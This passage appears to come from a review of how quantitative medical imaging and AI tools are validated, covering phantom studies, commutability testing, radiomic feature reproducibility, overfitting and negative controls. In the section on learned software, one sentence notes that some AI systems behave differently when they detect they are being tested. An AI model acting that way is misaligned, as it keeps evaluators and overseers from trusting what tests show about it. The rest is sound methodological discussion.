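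*ISIT-GEN* (2025) is a trial of this kind for a heart scan that uses a radioactive tracer. The researchers made 266 virtual patients from real CT scans segmented with TotalSegmentator, assigned a realistic amount of tracer to each organ, and inserted heart defects into 131 of the patients. They made 27 versions of each patient, which gave 3,537 samples with a defect and 3,645 without. For each patient without a defect, the 27 versions were identical, so the 3,645 samples contain no more anatomical variety than 135 patients.

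The known answer is less exact if a neural network generates the simulated patients. Killeen, Wan and Kulkarni (2025) worked on this approach in *Towards Virtual Clinical Trials of Radiology AI with Conditional Generative Modeling*, using a database of CT scans of people who had died. If such a network generates an organ from an outline, the organ may not fill the outline exactly, so the outline's volume only approximates the organ's.

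### A PET network and six spheres

The tracer in a PET scan is often a radioactive sugar that many tumours absorb quickly. Doctors express a tumour's uptake as a standardised uptake value (SUV), which adjusts for the dose and the patient's weight. A shorter scan records fewer of the tracer's radioactive decays, so the image is noisier.

*External phantom-based validation of a deep-learning network trained for upscaling* (Braune, Hosch and colleagues, 2025) tested a network that turns very short scans into images resembling full-length ones. Its developers had trained it on data from 387 patients, each scanned for about 30 seconds and then for 15 to 20 minutes. In a test on 33 patients, the network detected 79% of tumours and tended to underestimate uptake. The developers attributed this to the very short scans, but they could not check that explanation because nobody knew the true uptake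 in the tumours.

Braune and colleagues used a standard phantom, a torso-shaped tank containing six hollow spheres that represent tumours and range from 10 to 37 mm in diameter. They filled the tank with a weak solution of the radioactive sugar and the spheres with a solution about four times as concentrated. They later repeated this with a ratio of about 10 to 1. A gamma counter, which measures radioactivity directly, gave the true concentrations.

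They scanned each filling twice, once with the phantom bare and once with it wrapped in cooling packs 1 cm thick to imitate an obese patient. The packs cut the number of recorded decays by nearly half. Every scan lasted 900 seconds, but the scanner logged the time of each decay, so the researchers could reconstruct shorter scans from the same data, down to 5 seconds. The network processed all 52 sets of images, which covered every combination of two concentrations, two body sizes and 13 durations.

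The network removed noise very well. In the hardest case, a 5-second scan of the wrapped phantom at the 4:1 ratio, it cut background noise from 127% of the average signal to 26%.

The network was much worse at preserving uptake. In ordinary scans longer than 10 seconds, the measured concentration was 0.95 to 1.12 times the true one for every sphere wider than 10 mm. In the network's images, it was accurate only for the largest sphere and fell as the spheres got smaller. For the 10 mm sphere in the hardest case, it was just 0.2 times the true concentration. The true concentration in the sphere was only about four times that of its surroundings, so the measured value was slightly below the true background and the tumour had in effect disappeared.

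The errors in uptake were about as large in 200-second scans as in 40-second scans, which contradicts the developers' explanation. At the 4:1 ratio in the wrapped phantom, the two smallest spheres were visible in ordinary scans of 20 seconds or more, but in the network's images they stayed below the usual threshold for visibility even at 900 seconds. The network also added noise to the cleanest scans, bringing them closer to the noise level of the images it was trained to imitate.

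Braune and colleagues conclude that the network improves images more than an ordinary smoothing filter does, but for the 10-second scan, a 10 mm filter left less noise than the network (7.9% against 14.0%) and a smaller average error in uptake (0.71 SUV against 1.01). Their preference for the network is based partly on how the images look, and wide filters do blur small spheres.

They also scored the network's images against longer scans, which they chose because their noise level matched what the network tended to produce. The comparison with the gamma counter is better evidence because it does not depend on that choice. The study was external in that the phantom was scanned at another hospital, but one of the study's authors was also the first author of the paper that introduced the network.

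### Lung nodules of known volume

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of Four Deep Learning-Based CAD Systems and Manual Reading*, tested four commercial programs on artificial nodules in the Lungman phantom. They placed 28 nodules in 60 arrangements, with 169 placements in total, and produced 18 sets of images of each by varying the radiation dose and the reconstruction method.

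The four programs, all approved for clinical use, had average volume errors of 9.7%, 13.9%, 29.4% and 33.1%. Radiologists measuring on the original CT images had an average error of 15.0%. Because the true volumes were known, the comparison shows directly that the best program was more accurate than the radiologists on this phantom.

The two worst programs had large errors for solid as well as part-solid nodules, although Chen and colleagues attribute these errors exclusively to part-solid nodules, which have a dense core in a hazy surround. Errors were largest for part-solid nodules, at 55% and 44%, but those for solid nodules, at 27% and 25%, were still far above the 15% that Prokop and colleagues assume for repeat scans.

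These figures combine random error with bias, so they do not show how well the programs would detect growth. A bias of the same percentage on both scans would not affect the percentage change between them.

### The step from phantom to patient

A phantom study supports a claim about patients through an argument like this:

1. The researchers know the phantom's true values.
2. The method's results on the phantom are close to those values.
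3. The method treats the phantom as it treats patients.
4. So the method's results on patients are close to the truth.

Researchers can usually establish the first premise by careful manufacture or separate measurement, and the study itself tests the second. They often just assume the third, although *Delivering a Quantitative Imaging Agenda* warns that phantoms are far simpler than tissue. Gennaro and colleagues propose a 25-item checklist for reporting phantom studies. The items cover the description of the phantom, the reasons for choosing it, the sample size calculation and the study's limitations, but none covers evidence that the method behaves the same way on the phantom as on patients.

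Laboratory medicine calls this property commutability. Laboratories check their instruments with reference materials, which are samples with a certified content. A reference material is commutable if, for every method being compared, a given amount of a substance produces the same response in the material as in a patient's sample.

*Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification* (Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez, 2025) examined three reference materials for metals in blood. To keep the materials stable and uniform, the producers had broken open the blood cells, filtered out debris, added calcium and freeze-dried the result. They had also added metals to reach the intended concentrations. Any of these steps could change an instrument's response, even if the certified amount of lead is correct.

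### How to test commutability

Linsinger and colleagues sent laboratories 42 samples of donors' blood, about half of them with added metals, and six samples of each reference material. The laboratories measured the samples by different methods. Two methods may disagree on patients' blood, but a reference material is still commutable for them if they disagree by the same amount on the material.

An older way to judge the result is to plot one method against the other for patients' samples and check whether the reference material falls within the band expected to contain 95% of such samples. Imprecise methods make this check easier to pass, because more scatter widens the band. A newer approach sets a limit in advance on how far the methods' disagreement on the reference material may differ from their disagreement on patients' samples. One recommended limit is three eighths of the uncertainty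 that laboratories tolerate, or 3% if they tolerate 8%.

The same test could work for a kidney phantom. Suppose that software gives volumes 5% below those from MRI in patients, that the limit is 3 percentage points, and that the comparison has an uncertainty of ±1.5 points. The possible results are:

| Software relative to MRI, on the phantom | Difference from patients, in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
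| 6% lower | −0.5 to 2.5 | Commutable |
| 8% lower | 1.5 to 4.5 | Inconclusive |
| 12% lower | 5.5 to 8.5 | Not commutable |

Inconclusive results are common even in laboratory medicine. Most of Linsinger and colleagues' comparisons were inconclusive because the limits were tight and they had few samples. For a conclusive result, they would have needed about 20 samples of each reference material instead of six for most of the metals, and more than 80,000 for lead at one concentration. They then relaxed the limits, checked that the added uncertainty would still be tolerable, and classed the materials as commutable. This may be good enough for routine use, but it is weaker evidence than meeting the original limits. There is no universal standard for these limits, so *Strengthening the interpretation of longitudinal EQA data* had to set its own, 1.5% for sodium.

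A material can also be commutable for one instrument and not for another. *Commutability of external quality assessment materials for point‐of‐care glucose testing* compared five glucose meters with a laboratory analyser. Homemade whole-blood samples were commutable on three or four of the meters, depending on the concentration. Commercial control materials and pooled serum were not clearly commutable on any. By the same reasoning, evidence that a phantom suits one segmentation program may not apply to a competitor's program or to the next version of the same program.

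Braune and colleagues' data allow a rough version of this test, with the full-length scan as the second method. The average absolute difference in uptake between the network's images and the full-length scans was 0.91 SUV in patients and 1.01 SUV in the phantom, for the 10-second scan at the 4:1 ratio. This similarity supports applying the phantom results to patients, but the patients' tumours differed in size from the spheres, so the averages could be similar by chance.

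Blood laboratories can often use a slow but highly accurate method as one of the pair, but many scan measurements have no such method. If both methods are networks trained on similar patients, they might respond to a plastic kidney in the same wrong way. The phantom would then pass the test even though neither network responded to it as it would to a patient.

### Why commutability is harder to assume for learned software

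Developers can work out which properties a phantom needs when the software follows a simple rule. A program that counts voxels above −500 HU depends only on brightness, so a nodule phantom has to match patients in the brightness of the nodule, its edge and its surroundings. A neural network may depend on any pattern common in its training scans, and its developers cannot list all those patterns. Some AI systems also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

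A network may therefore fail on a phantom and still work on people. In Chen and colleagues' study, the three fully automatic programs identified only 35%, 10% and 0.2% of solid nodules as solid. The researchers found that the programs systematically classified these nodules as calcified, and treat this as a fault in the software. But the artificial solid nodules had a density of 100 HU. In *Do 3D CT Vision-language Models See the Nodule?*, Koser, Kirscher and colleagues (2026) gave their simulated solid nodules a density of 20 HU, which matched a sample of 33 real nodules without calcium. The programs in Chen's study may have been responding to plastic that was denser than most solid nodules in patients, but the phantom study alone cannot show whether they were.

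The opposite error is more dangerous. A network can pass a test on a phantom that lacks the difficult anatomy found in patients. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the nodules in their study were smooth spheres, which may have made the programs look better than they are. Nodules that have spikes or irregular edges, or that are attached to a vessel, are harder to outline.

### Realistic phantoms and inserted lesions

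One response is to build better phantoms. Hop, Dudurych and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic anthropomorphic chest phantom using 3D‐printed and cork‐integrated components*, put cork in the Lungman phantom to imitate lung tissue. *Impact of deep learning image reconstruction on volumetric accuracy and image quality* used smooth, lobed and spiky 3D-printed nodules of 4 to 9 mm, so researchers can test whether a program's error depends on shape.

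It is hard to know when a phantom is realistic enough. In *Hybrid phantom for lung CT*, radiologists and others compared another chest phantom's artificial nodules with real ones, but they knew they were looking at a phantom. Even a blinded test would show only that the phantom looks realistic to people, and a network may respond to differences in texture that no radiologist notices.

Inserted lesions avoid much of this problem because the rest of the scan comes from a patient. Koser and colleagues used them to test seven vision-language models, AI systems that answer written questions about images. They inserted nodules of six sizes and four densities into 55 chest scans and asked each model whether a nodule was present. As a control, they made sham edits that added the same noise in the same place but no nodule.

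Four of the seven models responded no more strongly to the nodules than to the sham edits, even at 30 mm. One of these, CT-CHAT, had seemed able to detect nodules in ordinary testing. On real scans similar to its training data, it ranked a scan with a nodule above one without in 72% of pairs. When the researchers digitally removed the nodules from most of those scans, its performance did not change, so it must have been relying on something else in the images.

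The sham edits were necessary because editing a scan can itself affect the result. In a similar test with pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), the added noise alone changed the scores of four models. Without the sham edits, one of the models would have appeared to detect the air.

Koser and colleagues also tested whether their artificial nodules were a fair substitute for real ones. They cut 30 real nodules out of other patients' scans and pasted them into the same 55 scans. The four models that had not responded to the artificial nodules did not respond to these either. The other three responded to 27, 17 and 14 of the 30, but on average less strongly than to artificial nodules of similar size. The artificial nodules therefore correctly showed which models could respond to a nodule at all, but may have overstated how well they did so. The artificial nodules had sharper edges, but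 softening those edges made only a modest difference.

This test measured detection, but a similar test of volume would be easy to set up because the researcher knows the inserted nodule's volume. If the researcher edited the finished image, as Koser and colleagues did, instead of the raw X-ray data, the test would still miss some errors that arise in the scanner.

### Checking the scanner instead of the algorithm

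Phantoms are more reliable for checking whether a scanner has changed. The phantom need not fully resemble a patient, as long as faults that affect patients' measurements also affect the phantom's. Korte and colleagues analysed scans of the diffusion phantom from 12 monthly sessions at one hospital and from 13 other sites with scanners from three manufacturers. The liquid in the vials should stay the same, so a change in the measured values would suggest a problem with the scanner or the analysis.

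*Methodological standards for body composition assessment* says the ideal way to calibrate CT scanners against one another would be to scan the same people on each. The radiation rules this out, so the paper recommends using phantoms, including after software updates.

Drug trials also use phantoms this way. *Phantoms for Quantitative Body MRI* (Keenan, Jordanova and colleagues, 2024) describes trials for a liver disease that typically admit only patients whose liver fat content is above a threshold of 6% to 10%. Each hospital first scans a phantom with vials of known fat content. Some trials also place the phantom under the patient during the scan, so that a wrong measurement of the vials reveals a faulty scan in time to repeat it.

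A scanner can pass such a check and still give wrong values in a moving organ. Keenan and colleagues cite experiments with a compressible phantom of the liver and pancreas that imitated breathing and the pulsing of blood vessels. The motion significantly biased diffusion measurements in parts of both organs, which a phantom of still vials could not have revealed.

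## Radiomics: computed features with no agreed quantity behind them

Most radiomic features have no true value to check a result against, unlike the volume of a phantom nodule. Of the 174 features the field has tried to standardise, 95 describe texture, and a texture feature is defined only by its formula. No instrument can independently measure a tumour's "contrast" or "cluster shade", so nobody can say that a given value is too high. Researchers can still check whether a program follows the formula, whether the result stays stable when the scanner changes, and whether it predicts anything about the patient.

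Researchers have published heavily on radiomics despite the lack of an outside quantity. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* (2026), a critical review, counts about 19,000 papers, two thirds of them from 2023 or later, but finds virtually no tools in routine use.

### From outline to prediction

A radiologist or a program first outlines the tumour. The software then resamples the scan to cubic voxels, because texture formulas compare neighbouring voxels, and a neighbour 3 mm above is not comparable with one 1 mm to the side. If the original voxels measure 1 × 1 × 3 mm, resampling to 1 mm cubes requires estimating values between the slices, while resampling to 3 mm cubes loses detail within each slice. The field's reference manual, *Image biomarker standardisation initiative* (Zwanenburg, Leger and colleagues, 2016), finds no clear reason to prefer either.

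Next, the software groups brightness into levels. It can give every level the same width, such as 25 HU, or divide each tumour's own range into a fixed number of levels, such as 32. With a fixed number of levels, one extreme voxel can change them all. If a tumour's brightness runs from 0 to 100 HU, 32 levels are about 3 HU wide. A single calcified voxel at 500 HU widens them to nearly 16 HU, and the rest of the tumour falls into seven levels.

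The software computes the features from these levels, and often again from filtered copies of the image, which can bring the total to more than a thousand. A statistical procedure selects the features that seem related to an outcome, such as whether the tumour is malignant, and a model combines them into a prediction.

### A texture feature worked by hand

Contrast is one of the simplest texture features. It is the mean squared difference in level between neighbouring voxels. Here is a patch of nine pixels that the software has grouped into two levels:

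1 1 2  
1 2 2  
2 2 1

Comparing each pixel with the one to its right gives differences of 0 and 1 in the top row, 1 and 0 in the middle row, and 0 and 1 in the bottom row. The contrast is the mean of the squared differences, which is 3/6, or 0.5.

Suppose the darker pixels measure 10 HU and the brighter ones 45 HU. If the levels are 25 HU wide and start at 0, the pixels fall into levels 1 and 2, as above. If the levels are 20 HU wide, the pixels fall into levels 1 and 3. Three of the squared differences are then 4, and the contrast is 12/6, or 2.0. The contrast has quadrupled for the same image, and neither value is wrong.

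Contrast also depends on the direction in which pixels are compared. In the original patch, comparing each pixel with the one below and to its right gives a contrast of 1.0, while comparing it with the one below and to its left gives 0. Software usually combines the directions, but there are several ways to do so. The reference manual lists the correct results for a CT scan of one lung tumour, processed with five sets of options. The tumour's contrast ranges from 5.95 to 19.2.

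Contrast would have a true value only for a stated voxel size, level width and amount of noise, and the manual leaves such choices largely to the researcher. The true volume of an organ can be defined as the value that a perfect scanner would give, because the measured volume settles on a fixed value as the voxels get smaller. This definition does not work for contrast, because neighbouring voxels become more alike as they shrink, and the contrast falls towards zero, which is uninformative.

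### What the benchmark values establish

For a given image and settings, the arithmetic behind a radiomic feature is either right or wrong. The Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI), an international collaboration of radiomics researchers, set out to check it. *The Image Biomarker Standardization Initiative* (Zwanenburg, Vallières and colleagues, 2020) describes how 25 teams, each with its own software, computed the same features from a digital phantom, a grid of 80 voxels of which 74 form the region to analyse. The voxels already contain whole numbers from 1 to 9, so the software does not have to resample the image or group its values. The phantom is small enough that the organisers could work out exact answers by hand for everything except the shape features.

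The teams disagreed widely at first. The organisers called the consensus on a value weak if fewer than three teams had obtained it, and it was initially weak for 232 of 302 values (77%). The teams corrected their software and resubmitted results about every four weeks. By March 2019 the consensus was weak for only 2 of 487 values. The teams did the same with the scan of the lung tumour, which also tested resampling and grouping, and eventually standardised 169 of the 174 features.

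Nine teams then computed the features on scans of 51 patients with soft-tissue sarcoma. Agreement was excellent for 166 features on CT and 164 each on PET and MRI. The test's design made agreement likely, because all the teams had the same images, outlines and settings, and the organisers left out any feature for which a team's software had not matched the reference values. The initiative later standardised image filters. Whybra, Zwanenburg and Andrearczyk (2024) report in *The Image Biomarker Standardization Initiative* that 458 of 486 features from filtered images were reproducible across nine teams.

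A program that matches the benchmark values very probably computes the formulas correctly. But the digital phantom is a single fixed file, so a match is no evidence that a feature would stay the same on a second scan or that it reflects anything in the patient.

Programs that comply with the standard can still differ. *Evaluating feature extraction reproducibility across image biomarker standardization initiative‐compliant radiomics platforms* (Shin, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) compared three compliant programs on the digital phantom. Of 215 standardised features, the programs computed 108, 120 and 172, and had only 64 in common. The correlations between programs across those 64 features were above 0.999, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because with only one phantom each correlation is calculated across a list of different features and the features with the largest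 values dominate it. For example, the standard subtracts 3 when calculating kurtosis (a measure of how often extreme brightness values occur). PyRadiomics, one of the three programs, does not, so its result is always 3 too high, an error that barely affects the correlation.

### Simulated changes to the scan

For more than a decade, researchers have studied how scanners affect radiomic features. In 2015, Mackin and colleagues used a physical texture phantom to compare CT scanners. Berenguer and colleagues warned in the title of their 2018 paper that CT features "may be nonreproducible and redundant".

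Yamamoto (2026), in *A Stability Atlas for IBSI Radiomics Features Using Synthetic Digital Phantoms*, instead simulated 15 random textures and computed 134 features for each under nine conditions: one without noise or blur, and eight with some combination of noise, blur, thicker slices and coarser brightness values. The median intraclass correlation coefficient across the conditions was only 0.13. Coding errors are unlikely to explain the results, because Yamamoto's code matched all 482 published values for the digital phantom.

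Only cluster shade had a coefficient above 0.9, at 0.992. It measures how lopsided the distribution of brightness is across pairs of neighbouring voxels, by averaging cubed deviations from the mean. Skewness, which measures lopsidedness across single voxels, came next at 0.885, followed by kurtosis (0.820) and median brightness (0.783).

The formulas help explain why cluster shade did best. It is an average of cubes, and noise that is equally likely to be positive or negative tends to cancel out of such an average. Skewness is less stable because it divides a similar average by the cube of the standard deviation, which noise increases. But Yamamoto's textures were Gaussian random fields, in which bright and dark deviations are equally likely. Any asymmetry in them arose by chance, so cluster shade may have reliably measured only that chance asymmetry.

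Contrast was much more sensitive to noise. For one texture, it was 0.26 without noise and rose to 0.60, 2.28 and 8.27 as the standard deviation of the noise increased to 10, 25 and 50 units. Blur lowered it to as little as 0.16. The increase follows from the formula. Independent noise with standard deviation σ adds 2σ² to the mean squared difference between neighbours, so if the levels are w units wide, contrast rises by about

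2σ² / w²

Yamamoto's measurements fit a w of 25, for which this expression predicts contrasts of 0.58, 2.26 and 8.26.

When conditions change, some features shift by a similar amount for every texture, which matters less if a hospital never changes its scanner. Sum variance, another texture feature, had a coefficient of 0.54 for agreement across conditions, but 0.98 when such shifts were ignored.

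Yamamoto argues that because the simulated changes are mild, features that fail in this simulation are unlikely to be stable on real scanners. But Yamamoto also describes the conditions as deliberately harsh, and the strongest noise in the main comparison had a standard deviation of 30, compared with 25 for the default texture. Features could well be more stable in a hospital that tightly controls its scan settings.

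### Real scanners and reconstructions

Experiments on real scanners also found large differences between systems. According to *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic*, Zhu and colleagues tested 93 features on five CT systems. Within the same system, 97.1% of features were repeatable from scan to scan, and the intraclass correlation across radiation doses averaged 0.945. Between systems, it averaged 0.157, and no feature exceeded 0.90. Testing on only one of these systems would have made nearly all the features look sound.

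The review also describes a study of patients with liver metastases in which only 11% of features remained reproducible when dose, slice thickness and reconstruction settings varied. Slice thickness had the largest effect. *Emerging role of quantitative imaging (radiomics) and artificial intelligence in precision oncology* mentions a similar figure, 10%, from its authors' own tests on patients and a phantom. *Reproducibility of radiomic features in CT images of NSCLC patients* reports more favourable results for lung cancer: scanner and tube voltage had no significant effect on the features, although one reconstruction setting did. However, the absence of a significant effect is weaker evidence of reproducibility than measured agreement.

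Features can change with how voxel spacing is handled, even when the scan and the outline stay the same. *Physically Aware Radiomics Without Interpolation* (Corral Fontecha, Miranda Bautista and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of handling spacing, using 196 features computed for 685 lung nodules on CT and 209 breast cancers on MRI. On CT, features from scans resampled to 1 mm cubes had a median intraclass correlation of 0.946 with those from the original scans. The paper's own method, which leaves the brightness values unchanged and puts the true spacing into the formulas, had a median of 0.998, though 55 of the 196 features were still below 0.90.

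As a control, they changed only the voxel spacing recorded in the file, setting it to a false 1 mm in every direction. The voxel values stayed the same, but some features changed, especially those based on the gradient, which is how steeply brightness changes with distance.

They then tested prediction models on patients from other datasets. For 63 patients with breast cancer, the models built with the false spacing had the highest areas under the curve (AUC, where 0.5 is chance), at 0.56 to 0.68. A false voxel size is unlikely to make a tumour's texture more informative, so differences of this size between the methods may well be due to chance. For 46 lung nodules, the models based on the original scans had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.65. If half the nodules were benign, as the published specificities imply, a model with no predictive ability would score between 0.33 and 0.67 in 95% of such samples.

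Features can also come from a foundation model, a large neural network that has learned general patterns from unlabelled images. Nobody wrote a formula for these features, so it is even less clear what they measure. *Evaluating the robustness of features generated by a foundation model from CT* (Aberle, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) extracted them from 59 lung screening scans, each in six versions (three levels of sharpness at two slice thicknesses). The mean concordance correlation with the reference version, which falls when values differ even if their order is the same, was between 0.937 and 0.984.

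These features were very stable, but all six versions came from the same scan, so the study did not test a new scanner or a second visit. Accuracy in identifying cancer still varied between versions. Only 7 of the 56 nodules with a known outcome were cancers, so if one cancer dropped from the highest predicted risk to the lowest, the AUC would fall by 0.14.

### Many features and few patients

Radiomics studies often have far more features than patients, which makes false findings almost inevitable. In *Rethinking feature reproducibility in radiomics* (2025), Demircioğlu computed 1,015 features for each of four datasets of 70 to 238 patients. Even if none of those features were related to the outcome, about 51 would appear to be related at the usual 5% significance level.

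Some of these false findings will look strong. The smallest dataset had 33 patients in one group and 37 in the other. With 1,015 independent features, the best would typically reach an AUC of about 0.74 by chance. Real radiomic features are highly correlated, but even if the 1,015 were equivalent to only 100 independent ones, the best would reach about 0.69. With 238 patients, the best of 1,015 independent features would reach about 0.63.

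The problem remains if some of the features are useful. Suppose ten of them predict the outcome, each with an AUC of 0.65. With 70 patients, about six of the ten would pass a test at the 5% level, but so would about 50 useless features, so about nine out of ten findings would be false. Dividing the significance level by 1,015 would remove nearly all the false findings, but each useful feature would then have only about a 3% chance of passing.

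Combining features makes it even easier to fit chance patterns. With 70 patients, a linear model that uses 69 features can normally fit any outcome perfectly, even one shuffled at random. Removing a few patients can also greatly change which features appear relevant, as *Reproducibility and interpretability in radiomics* (2025) warns.

Testing the model on new patients exposes most such errors, but only if those patients had no influence on the model. Researchers break this condition when they select features using all the patients and only then set some aside for testing. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* reports that this mistake raised the AUC by up to 0.15 across ten public datasets. Researchers can also break it through oversampling, in which software adds copies or imitations of patients from the rarer group. If they oversample before setting the test patients aside, near-copies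 of the same patient can end up in both the training and test sets. In one experiment, this mistake produced an AUC of 0.90 on random data.

The published literature largely fits these calculations. The review reports that, of 149 radiomics papers in leading radiology journals, 81% had no external validation and only one reported a negative result. In another sample, of 116 studies, only about one in ten had enough patients to train its model, and the median shortfall was 268 patients.

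### The case for keeping unstable features

Before fitting a model, many researchers discard features that vary between repeat scans. This shortens the list of candidates without using the outcome, so it does not add false findings. But a stable feature is not necessarily useful. As Demircioğlu points out, a patient's shoe size is highly reproducible, and a stable texture feature may just be a proxy for tumour volume.

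Demircioğlu also argues that discarding unstable features can remove useful information, because several features may carry it jointly. Suppose a tumour's volume predicts malignancy and the features are the tumour's areas on successive slices. If the patient lies a few millimetres further along the table on the second scan, every area may change, but their sum hardly does. Each feature would fail a reproducibility test even though together they give the volume.

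Yamamoto's noise correction uses the measured contrast and the noise level, both of which vary from scan to scan, to estimate the contrast that the image would have had without noise. The median error was 3.8% when Yamamoto supplied the true noise level and 11.1% when the software estimated it from the image. But the correction assumes that noise in one voxel is independent of noise in the next, and the error was 264% when Yamamoto used correlated noise.

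Demircioğlu tested the argument on scans of four kinds of tumour, comparing a slice 3 mm above the middle of each tumour with one 3 mm below it to imitate a repeat scan. Features counted as reproducible if their values in the two slices agreed well enough. Demircioğlu then trained models on all the features, only the reproducible ones, or only the rest. For liver metastases, the reproducible features gave the best model, in line with the usual advice. For the other three kinds of tumour, they did no better than the full set. In one of these, desmoid tumours compared with soft-tissue sarcomas, the non-reproducible features, which researchers would normally discard, outperformed the reproducible ones.

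The experiment does not show that scanner-dependent features are safe to use. Both slices came from the same scan, so the scanner and its settings never changed, and a feature could differ between slices because the tumour was different 6 mm away. Demircioğlu acknowledges that the results may not apply to external data, but cites a study by Wennmann and colleagues that used external datasets of patients with plasma cell disorders. In that study, the model with only reproducible features generalised best, but the model with all features was still more accurate.

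Demircioğlu makes no general recommendation and calls for a similar study on many more datasets. Until then, it seems reasonable to let a model use unstable features only if researchers have tested it on scans from the kinds of scanners doctors will use it with. If all the test scans come from the same scanner as the training data, the model can pass even if its features change completely on another scanner.

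## Testing whether the number reflects what its name says

A radiomic model that is supposed to measure a tumour's texture can predict well on scans from new hospitals even if it is only estimating the tumour's size. Construct validity is evidence that a number reflects the property it is named after rather than a correlate. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed the idea in 1955 for tests of traits such as anxiety, where no outside standard exists to compare a score with.

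Psychologists check that a measurement correlates with the things the property should be related to, and that it doesn't merely duplicate a simpler measurement. Suppose that software scores frailty from the muscle on a CT scan. Patients with worse scores should walk more slowly. This should hold even among patients of the same age, because otherwise a doctor could learn as much from age alone.

Showing that a measurement correlates with the right things is usually easier than showing that it adds information beyond simpler measurements, because many properties of patients are correlated. Older people tend to have less muscle, thinner bones and more calcium in their arteries, so a tool that measures one of these will correlate with the other two. Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Rethinking Machine Learning Model Evaluation in Pathology*. Software can predict from a microscope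 image of a pancreatic tumour whether the tumour has a mutation in the KRAS gene. But the mutation occurs almost exclusively in one subtype of pancreatic cancer, so the software may only be recognising the subtype.

### Negative controls

A negative control tests a method on data that lack the supposed signal. Javed and colleagues suggest training a cancer detector on only the background of microscope slides, which contains no tissue. If the detector performs better than chance, something in the background, such as a trace left by the scanner, must correlate with the diagnosis.

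Researchers can also run a negative control on an existing model by giving it altered images, as Koser and colleagues did when they erased nodules from chest scans. A drop in performance is ambiguous, because networks often fail on images unlike their training data. Researchers can instead train a new model on the altered images. If it performs as well as the old one, that level of performance did not require the missing signal, although the old model may still have used it.

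### A signature that survived shuffling

The best-known negative control in radiomics examined a signature, a small set of features that a model combines to predict survival. In *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development*, Welch, McIntosh and colleagues (2019) refitted a signature that Aerts and colleagues had published in 2014 and tested it on patients with lung cancer and head and neck cancer. They judged it by the concordance index (c-index), the share of comparable pairs of patients whose order of risk the model predicts correctly. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the signature scored 0.64 in external validation.

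Welch and colleagues then shuffled the voxel values at random. The tumours kept their outlines, but the shuffled images had no meaningful texture. Features from these images gave a c-index of 0.64 for head and neck cancer and 0.60 for lung cancer. Tumour volume alone also gave 0.64.

The formulas explain how the signature could survive. BHKLab's *Usage Guide*, from a Toronto laboratory whose head, Benjamin Haibe-Kains, was one of Welch's co-authors, lists a version with four features: energy, compactness and two forms of grey-level non-uniformity. Energy is the sum of the squared voxel values, so for a tumour of N voxels

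energy = N × mean squared voxel value

Energy is the sum of the squared voxel values in a tumour, so shuffling those values within the tumour does not change it. One tumour can easily have 50 times the volume of another, while the mean squared value usually varies much less, so energy depends mostly on the number of voxels.

Grey-level non-uniformity is based on runs, which are rows of adjacent voxels at the same brightness level. If a tumour has R runs and a share p_i of them is at level i, then

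grey-level non-uniformity = R × Σ p_i²

The sum measures how unevenly the runs are spread across the levels, as the name suggests. But R grows with the tumour, so a tumour twice as large with the same texture gets about twice the value. Compactness depends only on the outline, so shuffling does not change it. Welch and colleagues found that volume correlated strongly with three of the four features in their model, and concluded that the signature was a surrogate for volume.

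Equal c-indices alone would not justify that conclusion, because two predictors can each order 64% of pairs correctly using different information. If they were independent, combining them would typically raise the c-index to about 0.69. The shuffled images are stronger evidence. Shuffling removed the texture, yet the signature did as well as before in head and neck cancer, so texture had added nothing to its accuracy there. The lower figure for lung cancer means texture may have contributed slightly in that case. The experiment tested only this signature, and other features might capture useful information in a tumour's texture.

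### Looking for information beyond volume

Volume affects many other features. When researchers computed 841 features from public datasets of lung and head and neck cancers, nearly 30% correlated strongly with tumour volume. After they removed the volume-dependent features, grouping patients by the rest no longer separated those at high risk from those at low risk. This suggests that the earlier separation depended mostly on volume, but it isn't conclusive, because the grouping method ignores survival and may sort patients by whatever varies most, such as the scanner used.

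Removing every feature that correlates strongly with volume may not remove the information about volume. If ten features each have a correlation of only 0.5 with volume and are otherwise independent, their average has a correlation of 0.88 with volume, so a model that combines them can reconstruct it fairly well.

A feature that depends on volume can also look robust, because an outline usually changes less between scans than the brightness of individual voxels. *A multicenter study on radiomic features from T2-weighted images* (2020) used MRI scans of a pelvic phantom to find such features, looking for those that had a correlation above 0.8 with the region's shape and kept nearly the same values after shuffling. It recommended excluding these features before building a model, however repeatable they were.

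Some signatures do pass a comparison with volume. In *Non-invasive Liver Fibrosis Screening on CT Images using Radiomics* (2022), researchers trained one set of models on only the volume of the measured region and another on only the width of the pixels. Pixel width can reveal body size because technologists usually choose a wider field of view for larger patients. The radiomic features contained substantial information beyond volume, so the signature was not just a measure of volume, but other simple explanations remain. In a kidney cancer study, Lu, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) warn that slice thickness can also confound a signature. This could happen if, for example, the hospitals that use thicker slices also treat sicker patients.

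A larger test came from a competition at a group of Toronto hospitals. Kazmierski, Welch and colleagues (2021), in *A Machine Learning Challenge for Prognostic Modelling in Head and Neck Cancer*, gave participants scans and health records from 2,552 patients and asked them to predict who would die within two years. The organisers kept the most recently diagnosed 30% of patients for the final test and withheld their outcomes. The AUCs for some of the 12 entries and one variant of the winner were:

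| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Health records and tumour volume (winner) | 0.823 |
| Health records and tumour volume (runner-up) | 0.816 |
| Health records and radiomic features, same method as runner-up | 0.808 |
| Health records only, same method as winner | 0.798 |
| Images only, best neural network | 0.766 |
| Radiomic features only | 0.716 |

Replacing volume with radiomic features lowered the AUC from 0.816 to 0.808, so the features gave no visible benefit over volume. Kazmierski and colleagues conclude that radiomic features reduce performance, but the difference is tiny for a test with only about 100 deaths. Predictions from the radiomic features alone had a rank correlation of 0.85 with volume.

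The best image-only network is the main evidence on the other side. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with volume and were more accurate than volume alone, so the image contained information about survival that volume did not. That information may not have come from the tumour's texture, because the network's input also included a wider patch of the scan around the tumour, which could have shown wasted muscle or signs of age. Two other networks that combined images with health records scored about 0.78, no better than the best model using records alone. However, averaging all the entries improved on the winner, and an image-based network contributed most to the gain, so the images probably contained some information that the records lacked.

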